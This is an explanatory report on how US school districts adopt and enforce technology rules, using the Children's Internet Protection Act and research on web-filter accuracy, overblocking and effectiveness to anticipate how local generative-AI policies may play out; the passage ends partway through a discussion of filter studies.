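# What Earlier School Technology Rules Predict About Local AI Policies

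## How school technology rules are made and how their effects are measured

School technology rules are written rules on how students and staff use computers, networks, phones and software at school. In the United States, most come from school districts, which are local bodies that run groups of public schools, usually under an elected board. Since around 2000, districts have written rules on internet access, online safety, bullying by electronic message and, more recently, phones. They now also write rules on generative AI, which is software that produces text, code or images on request. Some states only advise districts to write an AI policy, while others, including Ohio, require one. Because AI rules are a few years old at most, the best available guide to what a local rule is likely to change is the record of the older rules, which covers two decades or more.

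### Who writes the rules

The federal government has no general power to run schools, and federal statutes bar the US Department of Education from dictating what schools teach. The federal government influences schools mainly through funding. USAFacts' *Education articles* put the federal share of public school funding at 11.7% in 2023–24, about $2,460 per student, with 45.8% coming from states and 42.5% from local sources. Congress attaches conditions to some of that money. For example, the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 makes internet filters a condition of certain federal funds. Districts that decline the money don't have to meet the condition. Federal agencies also publish guidance, which districts may ignore.

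States have more direct power. State constitutions require legislatures to provide public schools, and state law creates school districts. A legislature can therefore issue a mandate, which legally requires every district to adopt a rule on some subject, often by a fixed date. State education departments also issue their own guidance and sometimes a model policy, which is text that districts may adopt.

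The district's board then votes on a policy, and the superintendent, the district's chief administrator, has to carry it out. Boards seldom write policies from scratch. They can adopt the state's model or buy drafts from a school boards association. Principals turn the policy into a handbook with penalties, and teachers decide, lesson by lesson, whether to apply it. Many teachers also have classroom rules that are stricter or looser than the district's. The board, superintendent, principal and teacher can therefore each change or drop a state mandate before it reaches a student.

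There are thousands of these boards. The federal National Center for Education Statistics (NCES, 2024) counted 13,303 regular school districts in 2023–24, plus 4,212 agencies that contain only charter schools, which are publicly funded but operate outside the ordinary district structure. Together they teach most of the country's public school students, who numbered 49.3 million in 2024–25 according to the trade news site K-12 Dive.

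School districts vary widely in size. New York City, the largest, had 845,509 students in 2023–24, according to Ballotpedia's *Largest school districts in the United States by enrollment*. NCES's *Number and percentage distribution of regular public school districts and students* lists 2,532 districts with fewer than 300 students each in 2019–20. Together, those districts had about 382,000 students, less than half of New York City's enrollment.

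| Enrollment of district, 2019–20 | Districts | Share of districts | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 or more | 288 | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| 2,500 to 24,999 | 3,507 | 26.3% | 48.0% |
| 1,000 to 2,499 | 3,234 | 24.2% | 10.9% |
| Under 1,000 | 6,204 | 46.5% | 5.4% |

These proportions affect how to read almost any statistic about district policy. If only the 288 largest districts adopted a rule, a survey of districts would find adoption at about 2%, yet the rule would cover more than a third of students. A mandate for every district, by contrast, puts most of the paperwork on districts that teach few children.

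Small districts also have little technical capacity, meaning the staff, skill, time and money to examine, configure and check technology. The average district with under 300 students has about 150. At the national average of $21,100 per student, it would have a total budget of around $3.2 million. At the national ratio of 14.9 students per teacher, a figure Riser-Kositsky (2019) gives in *Education Statistics* from federal projections, it would have ten teachers. Small districts tend to spend more and hire more staff per student than these averages, but few could employ someone full-time to evaluate software. New York City can, but a mandate usually places the same duty on small districts.

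### Mandates, money and capacity

McDonnell and Elmore (1987) distinguished four policy instruments, the mechanisms a legislature can use to turn a policy goal into concrete action. They asked how these instruments relate to the problem being addressed and to the organizations that must respond. Department of Justice Canada's *There Ought to Be a Law!* lists the four as mandates, inducements, capacity building and system changing. Mandates are rules that are expected to produce compliance. Inducements provide money in return for specified actions. Capacity building invests money in skills, materials or staff for future benefits. System changing moves authority from one body to another, for example if a state took over the choice of classroom software from districts.

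Each instrument is based on a different assumption about why districts are not already doing what policymakers want. A mandate makes sense if districts are able to act but will not, or if they act unevenly. An inducement makes sense if they are able to act but have other uses for their money. Neither helps much if districts do not know how to act. For example, a legislature that orders a ten-teacher district to judge the privacy and accuracy of AI products is treating the district as unwilling when it lacks the expertise.

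Guidance and model policies fit awkwardly into this list of four. Schneider and Ingram's *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* has a better place for guidance in its five categories: authority, incentives, capacity-building, symbolic and hortatory tools, and learning. Guidance is mostly hortatory, an appeal that works on people who already share its aim. A model policy builds capacity in one respect, because it saves a small school board the cost of a lawyer, but it provides only the text, and someone still has to train the teachers and set up the software.

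Mandates are useful because they set a minimum standard for practice, so a child's protection depends less on which school district the family lives in. *Steady Work* (Elmore and McLaughlin, 1988), a RAND study of American school reform, gives rules a similar role, in which they set standards of fairness but do not prescribe solutions to practical problems.

### Four steps from a rule to a result

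A school rule has to get through four steps to do any good: adoption (the rule exists), enforcement (somebody applies it), behavior (students act differently) and outcome (learning or safety changes). Suppose a state, hoping to raise test scores, tells 100 districts to adopt a rule that students keep laptops closed unless the teacher asks for them.

| Step | Districts that get this far |
|---|---|
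| Adoption: the board passes the rule | 90 |
| Enforcement: most teachers apply it | 60 |
| Behavior: students spend less class time distracted | 30 |
| Outcome: test scores rise | 10 |

In this example, nine in ten districts adopt a rule, two-thirds of those enforce it, half of those see students change their behavior, and a third of those see scores rise. That leaves one district in ten, though no single step accounts for most of the drop.

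The losses have different causes. Adopting a rule takes one vote, so the ten districts that fail to adopt one have probably missed a deadline that nobody checked. Enforcement takes teachers' attention every day and leads to arguments with students, and the state does not pay for it. Behavior depends on what else students can do. If they close their laptops and use phones under their desks, the school has enforced its rule but students are still distracted. Outcomes depend on whether the behavior was holding scores down. The distraction may have reduced learning less than the legislature thought, or bored students may daydream when their laptops are closed.

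Suppose a state requires 100 districts to adopt a rule, and scores rise by 5 points in the ten districts that reach the last step but stay flat elsewhere. The average gain across all 100 districts is half a point. An evaluation of the mandate would find the half-point gain, and a study of only those ten districts would find the 5-point gain. Both results are correct, but the legislature needs the smaller one, because it can order districts to adopt a rule but cannot ensure that they all reach the last step. A principal who is confident of enforcing the rule may care more about the larger one, though the ten districts may have had some other advantage that contributed to their gains.

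The count of adopters can also overstate a mandate's effect. If 40 of the 90 districts with a laptop rule had one before the law passed, the mandate produced at most 50 new rules, but the "90% compliance" in an official report includes the other 40.

The steps do not always depend on one another, either. Some students obey a rule just because the school announced it, even if nobody enforces it. Some rules serve purposes that test scores do not measure, such as supporting a teacher in a dispute with a parent. A rule can also do harm at any step, so a full evaluation has to look for harm as well as missing benefits.

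### Rules adopted for show

One theory explains the gap between adopting rules and enforcing them without assuming that anyone is lazy or short of money. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organizations take on many of their formal features, such as departments, programs and written procedures, because society considers them proper. These features bring legitimacy and funding whether or not they work, and an organization without them looks negligent.

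School districts were one of Meyer and Rowan's main examples of organizations that survive more by conforming to accepted categories, such as certified teachers and recognized courses, than by proving results. Districts can do this because they have a near monopoly on their students and receive funding almost automatically. The quality of their graduates is also hard to check. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can examine a car, but "legal action cannot as easily discredit a high school graduate."

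Such an organization has general rules but particular classrooms, so strict inspection would keep turning up places where a rule does not fit or nobody follows it. The usual solution is what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The organization keeps the rule, inspects lightly, states its goals vaguely, and leaves daily work to professionals on the assumption that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan add that ready-made elements are so widely available that "it takes only a little entrepreneurial energy to assemble them into a structure." A model policy is a clear example of such an element.

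Decoupling is different from fraud, because the staff in Meyer and Rowan's account are often committed people who make things work informally, sometimes by breaking the rules. A teacher who lets a class keep laptops open for a programming lesson has departed from the district's policy, and the students are probably better off. Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical, offering propositions and illustrations but no measurement of how often districts behave this way. It is also old. Since 2002 federal law has required annual testing in reading and mathematics, which makes it harder for schools to play down achievement data as Meyer and Rowan said they did. But those tests do not measure whether anyone follows a district's technology rules, so the old incentives remain largely in place for those rules.

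Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how legislation can contribute to the same pattern. Her 1992 article, as summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, notes that the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure their own compliance. Her book *Working Law* (2016) argues that employers created practices that, in the words of the review essay *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), "appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change discrimination on the ground," and that courts came to accept those practices as compliance. A law that requires each district to have a policy on some technology but lets the district decide its content has the same structure.

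Corporate law offers a parallel. Many American statutes reduce a firm's liability if the firm can show that it has an "effective" internal compliance program. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that such programs deter the conduct they prohibit, and growing evidence that they do not.

Vague laws can still lead organizations to commit resources. In the 1970s, American employers hired staff and set up offices to deal with federal employment rules whose meaning was unclear, and an office created for show may later attract people who take its purpose seriously. The 2019 review essay leaves open the question of when symbolic structures might become effective. For schools, the theory is therefore a reason to look for evidence of enforcement in every case, but it can't replace that evidence.

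### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers who study school rules rely on a handful of methods, and the laptop rule can illustrate them all.

The simplest way to measure a rule's effect is to compare results before and after it. If a district's average score was 60 the year before the rule and 63 the year after, the rule may have caused all, some or none of the gain. The district may also have bought a new textbook, or scores may have been rising everywhere. Schools also tend to adopt rules after an unusually bad year, and the following year tends to be more ordinary with or without a new rule.

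A survey can compare many schools at once. If students at schools with a laptop rule report less distraction than students elsewhere, that correlation could mean the rule reduces distraction, or that orderly schools are more likely to adopt rules. If the schools with the worst distraction are the ones that adopt rules, the rules will instead appear to cause distraction. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as family income, but not for unmeasured ones, such as the quality of the principal.

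Difference-in-differences combines the two approaches by comparing the change over time in places that adopted a rule with the change in places that did not. Suppose scores rose from 60 to 63 in the adopting districts and from 62 to 64 in the others. The adopters gained three points and the others two, so the estimated effect is one point. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without the rule, both would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups moved in parallel for several years beforehand. Even if they did, the estimate could still include the effect of something else the adopters did in the same year, such as raising school funding.

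Estimates can also be wrong when districts adopt a rule in different years. A simple version of the method uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones, so if the rule's effect grows with time, the estimate can be too low or even have the wrong sign. Newer versions of the method correct for this. If the researcher compares states with and without a mandate, the estimate measures the effect of the mandate after all the losses along the four steps. An effect of half a point is hard to detect. If a study has a margin of error of two points either way, the result would probably be "no significant effect," which is compatible with no gain and also with a gain well above the true one.

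A randomized experiment solves the comparison problem by using a lottery to decide which schools get the rule, so the two groups are alike on average, including in ways nobody measured. Such experiments are rare because school boards dislike assigning rules by lottery, and they have limits. The schools are usually volunteers. With only 20 schools, chance differences between them can hide a small effect, even if they enroll many thousands of students. The researchers may also supply training and reminders that an ordinary district would not have, in which case the experiment measures the rule's effect when it is enforced unusually well.

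All of these methods depend on what the researcher counts, and what people say differs greatly from what they do. Students asked whether they would follow a laptop rule may give the answer that sounds good, or may mispredict their own behavior. Administrators asked to certify that their schools enforce a policy have an obvious reason to say yes. Surveys remain useful for things that only the respondent knows, such as whether a student feels safe. Classroom visits and device records are better for measuring behavior, but device records cover only what the school can see. If a student closes the school laptop and picks up a personal phone, the district's logs look the same as if the student had started paying attention.

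## The federal internet filtering law and how districts carried it out

A web filter is software that blocks web pages by address, category or content. Almost every public school in the United States runs one, in large part because of the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which President Bill Clinton signed on December 21, 2000. Congress set the broad aim of keeping children from seeing pornography on school and library computers, and left most of the practical choices to local bodies.

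### What CIPA requires

In McDonnell and Elmore's terms, CIPA is an inducement. The money behind it comes from E-Rate, a federal program that discounts internet and telecommunications costs for schools and libraries. Jaeger and Yan (2009), in *One Law with Two Outcomes*, put the discounts at 20% to 90% and the program's spending at about $2.25 billion a year, with roughly 90% going to public schools. A district with a $50,000 internet bill and an 80% discount pays $10,000, but it pays the full $50,000 if it refuses to filter.

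The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees E-Rate, turned the statute into working rules in *Federal-State Joint Board on Universal Service* (2001). A district that wants discounted internet access has to:

1. Write an internet safety policy. The policy has to deal with minors' access to inappropriate material, their safety in email and chat rooms, hacking and other unlawful activity, the release of their personal information, and ways to restrict material that is harmful to them.
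2. Give public notice and hold at least one public hearing or meeting on the policy.
3. Run a "technology protection measure," which in practice means a filter, on every computer with internet access, including those that only staff use.
4. Monitor what minors do online. The FCC's plain-language guide, *Children's Internet Protection Act*, explains that this does not mean tracking individual users, so a teacher who watches the screens can satisfy it.
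5. Certify every funding year that it is enforcing the policy.

Congress added a duty to teach online safety in 2008.

The filter has to block three kinds of image. Obscene images show sexual conduct in a way that offends community standards and have no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Child pornography shows minors in sexual conduct. Images "harmful to minors" show nudity or sexual activity and have no serious value for minors, though adults may have a right to see them. A minor here is anyone under 17. The filtering duty covers only these images, so districts need not block text, however explicit, or games, social networks and video sites that don't carry such images.

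The only penalties are financial. A district that does not certify gets no discount until it does. A district that certifies and then knowingly fails to comply must repay the discounts for that period, but it can receive them again once it fixes the problem.

While the FCC was writing the rules, some groups that sent comments asked it to make districts certify that their filters worked, post the name of the filter's vendor, or count how often the filter wrongly blocked a page. The FCC refused because the statute did not require any of this and it would burden schools. It assumed that districts would honor their certifications, and expected that it would "rarely, if ever, be called upon to look beyond that certification." It also estimated that checking the box on the form would take no more than a minute. Federal officials could therefore see whether a district had adopted a policy, but they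 collected no data on how well its filter worked.

### Why Congress attached the rule to money

Congress had already tried twice to regulate the internet directly. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send or post indecent material to people under 18, and the Supreme Court struck it down for violating free speech. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 was narrower and applied to commercial websites, but publishers challenged it in court. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported that the Supreme Court had heard the case twice and that an injunction still blocked enforcement. Smith (2005), in *Internet*, a later report from the same service, noted that lower courts had found parts of both laws and of CIPA unconstitutional.

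Both earlier laws punished people for what they published. CIPA instead restricts what people can receive online, and only at institutions that take federal money, where Congress has wide power to set terms. Congress could not use a spending condition to cover homes, coffee shops or bookstores, so the whole burden fell on schools and libraries.

The American Library Association, along with libraries, patrons and web publishers, sued over the library provisions, and a three-judge federal court struck them down in 2002. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), without a majority opinion. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, concluded that a library would not violate the First Amendment if it chose to filter on its own. He reasoned that librarians have always decided what to put on the shelves,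 that most of them leave out pornography, and that filtering it online is the same kind of choice. In his view, Congress could therefore decline to pay for unfiltered access, and libraries could still offer it with their own money.

The justices knew that filters both overblock, stopping pages the rule does not cover, and underblock, letting through pages it does cover. Rehnquist responded to the overblocking problem by saying that a patron could ask a librarian to unblock a site and an adult could have the filter turned off. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, whose votes decided the case, also relied on this. Kennedy added that if some libraries turned out to be unable to unblock sites, someone could bring a new challenge on those facts.

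Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, partly because he thought libraries should be free to decide for themselves whether to filter. By 2000, 7% had chosen to filter all their terminals, and he objected to Congress imposing that choice on the other 93%. He also warned that underblocking would give parents "a false sense of security."

The case concerned libraries, but Jaeger and Yan conclude that it nearly rules out a similar challenge by schools. Yet the safeguard that mattered to Kennedy and Breyer is much weaker in a school. Under the E-Rate rules, staff may turn the filter off only while an adult is using the computer. Students can only ask for a particular site to be unblocked, if the district accepts such requests.

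### Adoption in schools and libraries

Schools adopted filters quickly. Jaeger and Yan, drawing on federal surveys, report that 96% of public schools were filtering in 2001, 99% in 2002, 97% in 2003 and 100% in 2005. The 2001 figure is too high because NCES's *Internet Access in U.S. Public Schools and Classrooms* counted schools with internet access that used "various technologies or procedures" to control what students saw, which would include schools that relied only on staff monitoring. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, gives a breakdown in its *Study of Technology Protection Measures in Section 1703* (2003), a report that CIPA required. Of the schools in the 96%, 91% relied on staff monitoring, 87% had blocking or filtering software, and 80% had parents sign a contract, so about 84% of connected schools had an actual filter.

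Even 84% is high for 2001, because the first certifications were not due until October 28 of that year, and a district could meet the deadline by certifying that it was still arranging to buy a filter. Jaeger and Yan write that only a small portion of schools and libraries had filters before CIPA, which is hard to reconcile with 84% within a year unless districts rushed to buy them. Some schools probably had filters already, in which case CIPA accounts for only part of the total.

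Libraries moved more slowly, and many refused. In 2008, at least 51.3% of public libraries were filtering because they took E-Rate money directly or through a larger organization. State laws may have pushed the true share higher. Another 31.6% chose not to apply for the money because they wanted to avoid CIPA, up from 15.3% two years earlier. Libraries could also keep their telephone discounts and give up only the internet ones. EduTech, a North Dakota state agency that supports school technology, noted that many did so for policy reasons.

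Jaeger and Yan offer several reasons for the gap, and the plainest is money. A typical public school had between 100 and 500 computers, while a library averaged fewer than 11. Between 2000 and 2003, schools received about $12 billion from E-Rate and public libraries a little over $250 million, so refusing to filter would have cost a school system far more than a library.

Jaeger and Yan also point to differences in who supervises the certification. School districts and state education departments oversee it for schools, while each library organization handles its own, under a federal library agency. This explanation is weaker than it looks, because schools and libraries certify to the FCC on the same form. But a district has authority over all its schools, so one decision in its central office can put a filter on thousands of computers.

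Professional values seem to have mattered at least as much. Nearly everyone who uses a school computer is a minor, and parents expect the school to protect them. Librarians also serve adults, many of whom have no other internet access, and their profession has a long tradition of defending the reader's right to choose. No organized group in schools had a comparable objection. Schools and libraries faced the same conditions and penalty, but libraries, whose staff objected to the law's aim, adopted filters at about half the rate of schools.

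### Choosing from a vendor's list

No filter applies CIPA's definitions, which come from court cases about obscenity. Filtering companies use software to collect web pages, sort the pages into their own categories, such as dating, news, violence or adult content, and sell the result. Districts choose which categories to block and can add or remove individual sites. At the trial in the library case, the court found that the products of the time sorted pages by their text, although the law covered only images. Commenters told NTIA that the companies' categories rarely matched the statute and that customers could not adjust them to match. The government's witnesses at the trial estimated wrongful blocking at between 6% and 15% for the products they examined.

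The district usually can't see which sites a category contains. Companies told NTIA that their lists were expensive to build, that competitors would copy them, and that publishing a list of pornographic sites would itself harm children. Some vendors let customers type in an address to see how the filter had classified it, but this helps only a person who already knows which site to worry about. One vendor said it received over 60,000 requests to change a listing in the first seven and a half months of 2002, reviewed each within two days, and acted on a fifth of them.

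The names of filter categories can also mislead. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by the nonprofit news organization The Markup, describes a "sexual content" category in the filter sold by Securly, whose products more than 20,000 schools use. The category covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy websites, and Securly's definition excludes pornography. An administrator who selects "sexual content" to comply with CIPA would therefore block the Trevor Project, which runs suicide prevention services for LGBTQ+ young people, but no pornographic sites. Securly told The Markup that the category helps schools avoid overblocking because they can allow such sites for the right age groups, but this depends on someone at the district reading the definition.

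The FCC has continued to hold that local bodies should make these decisions. In its 2011 order (Federal Register, 2011), it wrote into the rules that the school board or other local authority determines what is inappropriate for minors. It also declined to define "bona fide research," the purpose for which staff may turn off a filter for an adult. Responding to an audit that had faulted a school for allowing Facebook and MySpace, the FCC said in the same order that such sites are not harmful to minors in themselves and that schools do not have to block them. The Markup reads this as a finding that blocking social media altogether is inconsistent with CIPA, but the order only protects districts that allow these sites and does not prohibit others from blocking them.

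### What educators told Congress in 2003

Two years into the law, NTIA invited comments and received 42, from schools, libraries, associations, academics, government agencies and technology vendors. The agency announced that commenters had expressed "overwhelming satisfaction" with local internet safety policies and concluded that the available technology could meet most, if not all, of schools' needs. Commenters most praised the freedom to fit a policy to their own community. Some schools combined a filter with staff supervision and signed agreements. The volunteer technology coordinator at one Albuquerque school wrote that it used supervision and a list of approved sites instead of a filter, because filters were unreliable and the school could not afford to train its staff.

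The complaints were mostly about the filters. Teachers in a Missouri program planned lessons at home on program-issued laptops, then discovered in front of the class that the school's filter blocked the sites. When the Consortium for School Networking, an association of school technology staff, asked its members how long it took to get a site unblocked, the answers ranged from under five minutes to a week. Some institutions had no procedure for unblocking sites. Many educators did not know how to disable the filter or set it differently for older and younger students, although many products had the feature.

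The 42 volunteers who commented to NTIA, some of whom sold filters, cannot represent thousands of districts, and satisfaction with a written policy does not measure what the policy did. Still, the comments suggest that districts were good at consulting the community and writing a policy, which resembled their ordinary work, but struggled with the software.

NTIA's two recommendations were that vendors offer training on their products and that Congress broaden the definition of a technology protection measure so that schools could try other tools. Neither would have given a district someone with time to learn the settings. E-Rate did not pay for filters, so districts also had to find the money themselves, and one commenter noted that schools worried about cost often chose cheaper, less sophisticated products.

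### What filters block

The Markup's investigation gives the most direct look available at the filters themselves. Its reporters requested records from 26 districts and received them from 16, in 11 states. Most of the ten that refused cited cybersecurity. Filters in the 16 districts logged over 1.9 billion blocks in one month.

That figure can count one page visit several times, because the filter also logs each advertisement or image it removes from a page, and the student may not notice the removal. The reporters chose many of the districts because of news coverage of their library book removals, so the sample probably leans toward more restrictive districts.

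In the 13 districts that released the categories of blocked content, the most frequent were games, social media, advertising, entertainment, audio and video, and search engines. Pornography and nudity did not reach the top ten in any district and reached the top twenty only in Seattle and in Palm Beach County, Florida. Most of what the software blocks day to day therefore has little to do with the images that Congress wrote the law about. The low rankings do not mean that the filters failed to stop pornography, since students may seldom look for it on a school device, perhaps because they know the filter is there.

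Some blocking was plainly accidental. In Forsyth County, Georgia, which blocks a fairly narrow set of categories, the filter stopped videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week. Other blocking followed from a deliberate rule. Officials in Rockwood, Missouri, and Manatee County, Florida, said they keep a category blocked unless it has an educational purpose. Manatee students could not open their local public library's catalog.

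| Can students appeal a blocked site? | Districts (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Yes | 3 |
| Only through a teacher | 3 |
| No | 10 |

Manatee's chief technology officer told The Markup that modern filters sort the web well and that few teachers ask for changes. However, a low number of requests is weak evidence of accuracy if students cannot make them or do not know that they can. In 2023, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, asked students and teachers about filters. Nearly three-quarters of students said that filters made it hard to complete assignments, and 57% of teachers, who have less reason to exaggerate, said the same of their students. The share of teachers was 62% in high-poverty schools and 50% in schools with less poverty. Students with a phone and a data plan can get around the filter, as several told The Markup they did, but students without them may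 have no other way to reach a blocked page.

### Why blocking too much is the safe choice

CIPA penalizes districts for blocking too little but not for blocking too much. Suppose a vendor's category contains 1,000 sites, 20 of which carry images the law covers. If a district leaves the category open, a student may find one of the 20, a parent may complain, and the district may have to defend its E-Rate discounts. If the district blocks the category, students lose access to 980 lawful sites, but the district breaks no FCC rule. Checking every site at three minutes each would take 50 hours, and the district could not do it anyway because the vendor does not release the list.

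In 2001 some commenters asked the FCC to treat a failure to protect people's right to information as a violation of CIPA. The FCC declined because the statute did not require this.

The risk of losing money appears small. The FCC presumed that Congress did not mean to punish schools that act reasonably and in good faith, and a district that unblocks a harmless site is not breaking the law. But a district without a lawyer or a filtering specialist may not know that. Schools told NTIA they hesitated to override the filter for fear of breaching CIPA, and the audit over Facebook suggests the fear had some basis.

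The penalty doesn't explain all of the blocking, however. Games and music sites head the lists because teachers want students to pay attention, and many districts would presumably block them without CIPA. In those cases, the law put filters in every school and gave districts a justification for using them. In Rockwood, the message on a blocked page cites both CIPA and the district, so a student who can't open an essay on the *Odyssey* can't tell whether Congress or a local administrator made the decision.

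Courts can act against overblocking when it violates the Constitution. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the Camdenton district in Missouri because its filter blocked websites supportive of LGBTQ+ people while allowing sites hostile to them. A federal court in the state ruled for the ACLU because a public school may not favor one viewpoint in this way. Some families have won changes without a lawsuit. In Katy, Texas, a student named Cameron Samuels appealed to the school board, which unblocked the filter's "human sexuality" category for high schools. The board later refused a parent's request to open the Trevor Project's site to elementary schools.

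A lawsuit or an appeal usually changes filtering in only one district. More than a decade after the Camdenton ruling, the filter in Rockwood, 150 miles away, was still blocking the Trevor Project for middle schoolers while allowing sites that oppose LGBTQ+ rights. Rockwood's chief information officer told The Markup that he had not heard of the Camdenton case.

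## Whether filters kept students from harmful or distracting material

By 2005 every public school in the federal survey reported controlling internet access, so schools had clearly adopted CIPA's filtering requirement. The requirement was also easier to enforce than most school rules, because a filter checks every page without a teacher's attention. But filters help students only if they sort pages correctly, reduce the harmful or distracting material students see, and improve students' safety or learning as a result. The evidence on sorting is detailed but old. The evidence on exposure comes mostly from homes, and the best evidence on learning comes from Portugal.

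### How accurately filters sort pages

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital rights group that opposed CIPA, worked with the Online Policy Group, another nonprofit, to test SurfControl and N2H2's Bess, two of the filters schools used most. The researchers turned every topic in the state curricula of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina into a search phrase of ten words or fewer and searched Google for it. They kept up to 50 results per topic, for a total of 973,215 pages, including repeats, and checked each page against both filters. They tested Bess as one public high school had set it up, and SurfControl through the company's own online tool.

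| Filter and settings | Share of pages blocked |
|---|---|
| Bess, as set at one high school | 3.24% |
| SurfControl, ten "core" categories | 0.28% |
| SurfControl, core plus three more categories | 0.36% |
| SurfControl, every category | 69.79% |

If 30 students each open ten search results, Bess would block about ten of the 300 pages, and SurfControl on either of its two common settings would block about one. EFF doubted that many schools switched on every category, but SurfControl blocked about 250 times as many pages on its strictest setting as on its mildest, and the settings differed only in which categories the customer had selected.

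For a sample of the blocked pages, the researchers next judged whether a court would probably find that CIPA required the block. They answered no for 291 of the 294 Bess pages and 315 of the 324 SurfControl pages. EFF therefore reported that 97% to 99% of the blocked pages were blocked unnecessarily, but Bess's unnecessary blocks made up only about 3.2% of everything the searches returned.

EFF's standard is also severe, because it counts an error even when a school deliberately blocks something CIPA doesn't cover, such as games. It is fairer to test whether the software followed its own category definitions, and by that test the two products miscategorized between a third and a half of the blocked pages. SurfControl classified a guide to punctuation as adult content. Bess blocked 42% of the results for a lesson on keeping hands clean, apparently because many of them concerned an Alanis Morissette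 song called "Hands Clean."

EFF has weaker evidence on underblocking. The researchers searched the text of the unblocked pages for sexual words, read any page with at least three of them, and found three pages that Bess should have blocked and eight that SurfControl should have. If the sample of blocked pages is representative, Bess blocked roughly 300 pages that CIPA covers, although that estimate rests on only three sampled pages. Three misses against 300 correct blocks would be a good record, but the word search would have missed pornographic pages with little text, and students looking for pornography would not start from curriculum topics as the test did. The test therefore measured how much the filters interfered with schoolwork much better than how well they protected students.

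University of Michigan researchers compared six filters for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy nonprofit, and rated Bess, N2H2's filter, the most effective against pornography, according to the news report *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*. In EFF's test, Bess blocked nine times as many curriculum pages as SurfControl did on its broader common setting. The National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC) reviewed many other tests and found heavy overblocking in nearly all of them. Most of those testers only listed sites that a product blocked, which shows that filters make mistakes but not how often.

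Filters have changed too much since 2003 for EFF's percentages to apply to current products. The Markup's records show filters removing single images and advertisements from a page, where the older products blocked the whole page. Filters also now have to find pornographic posts on social media sites that mostly carry other things, as well as recognize pornographic websites. Phones, computers and browsers come with filters built in, and British internet providers switch theirs on by default for new customers. Even so, the Georgia filter that blocked videos about Picasso and the days of the week made the same kind of mistake EFF found two decades earlier. Districts also still choose the categories, and that choice accounted for the largest differences in EFF's test.

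### Whether young people with filters see less harmful material

Even an accurate filter may not change what teenagers see, because they may see the blocked material on another device or at a friend's house. Two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute compared families with and without home filters to look for a difference in what teenagers saw.

The first study, *Internet Filtering Technology and Aversive Online Experiences in Adolescents* (Przybylski and Nash, 2017), used interviews that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, commissioned in 2015. Interviewers visited 515 adolescents aged 12 to 15 and questioned each one separately from a parent or other caregiver. Of the caregivers, 115 used their internet provider's filter, 277 did not, and 123 did not know whether they did. The adolescents reported whether they had any of seven bad experiences online in the past year, including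 seeing sexual material that made them uncomfortable, receiving frightening messages, and being impersonated.

About one in seven reported at least one such experience. Those in filtered homes were no less likely to, and they were more likely to report feeling pressure to share photos or personal information. Przybylski and Nash also calculated how many times better each result fitted filters having no effect than filters protecting adolescents. The ratios ran from 1.4, which is close to even, to 12.3, which is strong evidence of no effect. Nearly 10% of the adolescents said they knew how to get around a filter, but this did not explain the results.

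The study provides little evidence about pornography specifically. Only 2% of the adolescents, about ten people, reported sexual material that had made them uncomfortable, and a comparison based on so few people could easily miss a real effect. A filter also can't do much about impersonation or pressure from friends, which were on the list too.

Przybylski and Nash's second paper, *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), dealt with both problems by asking only about sexual images and using a much larger sample. A 2010 survey of families in 23 European Union countries, Norway and Turkey provided usable answers from 13,176 pairs of one caregiver and one child aged 11 to 16. Of the caregivers, 23% said they used parental controls or another way of blocking websites. The children filled in a paper questionnaire about the past year and sealed it in an envelope,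 which gave them less reason to hide anything.

Przybylski and Nash calculated a "number needed to filter," adapted from a measure doctors use to judge treatments. It is the number of households that would have to use a filter for one more adolescent to avoid the material for a year. Among adolescents in households without filters, 17.3% had seen images of nudity, compared with 11.6% in households with filters. If filters caused the whole 5.7-point difference, about 17 households would have to use one to spare one adolescent.

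| Seen online in the past year | Without a filter | With a filter | Households needed to spare one adolescent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 17.3% | 11.6% | 17 |
| "Private parts" | 11.8% | 8.0% | 26 |
| People having sex | 12.8% | 8.6% | 24 |
| Sex shown in a violent way | 3.7% | 2.4% | 77 |
| Any of these | 23.2% | 16.5% | 15 |

The researchers had decided that a useful filter should take fewer than ten households to spare one adolescent from exposure, and none of these results met that test. That cutoff is a debatable judgment. It comes from medicine, where unnecessary treatment can be expensive or dangerous, whereas a home filter costs little and its main harm is overblocking. The cutoff is also impossible to meet for rare material. Only 3.7% of unfiltered adolescents had seen violent sexual images, so even a perfect filter would have to be installed in 27 households to spare one adolescent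 from them. Exposure was about a third lower in filtered homes, so someone reading the same table could reasonably call the filters worthwhile.

The more serious problem is that the filters may not have caused the difference. Parents of younger children use filters more, and younger children see less sexual material. In this survey, 28.7% of parents of 11-year-olds used a filter, compared with 14.7% of parents of 16-year-olds, while exposure to any of the four kinds of material rose from 7.5% at age 11 to 35.4% at age 16. If the age groups were about equal in size, age alone would produce a gap of about three percentage points between filtered and unfiltered homes, nearly half of the 6.7-point gap in the last row of the table. Parents strict enough to use a filter may also supervise their children in other ways.

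Przybylski and Nash then collected new data to see whether the result held up. They preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan beforehand so they could not pick a favorable analysis afterward. They surveyed 1,004 British adolescents aged 14 and 15 and their caregivers, a sample size chosen to give a 95% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. Nearly half of the caregivers used filters, which by then covered phones as well as home broadband.

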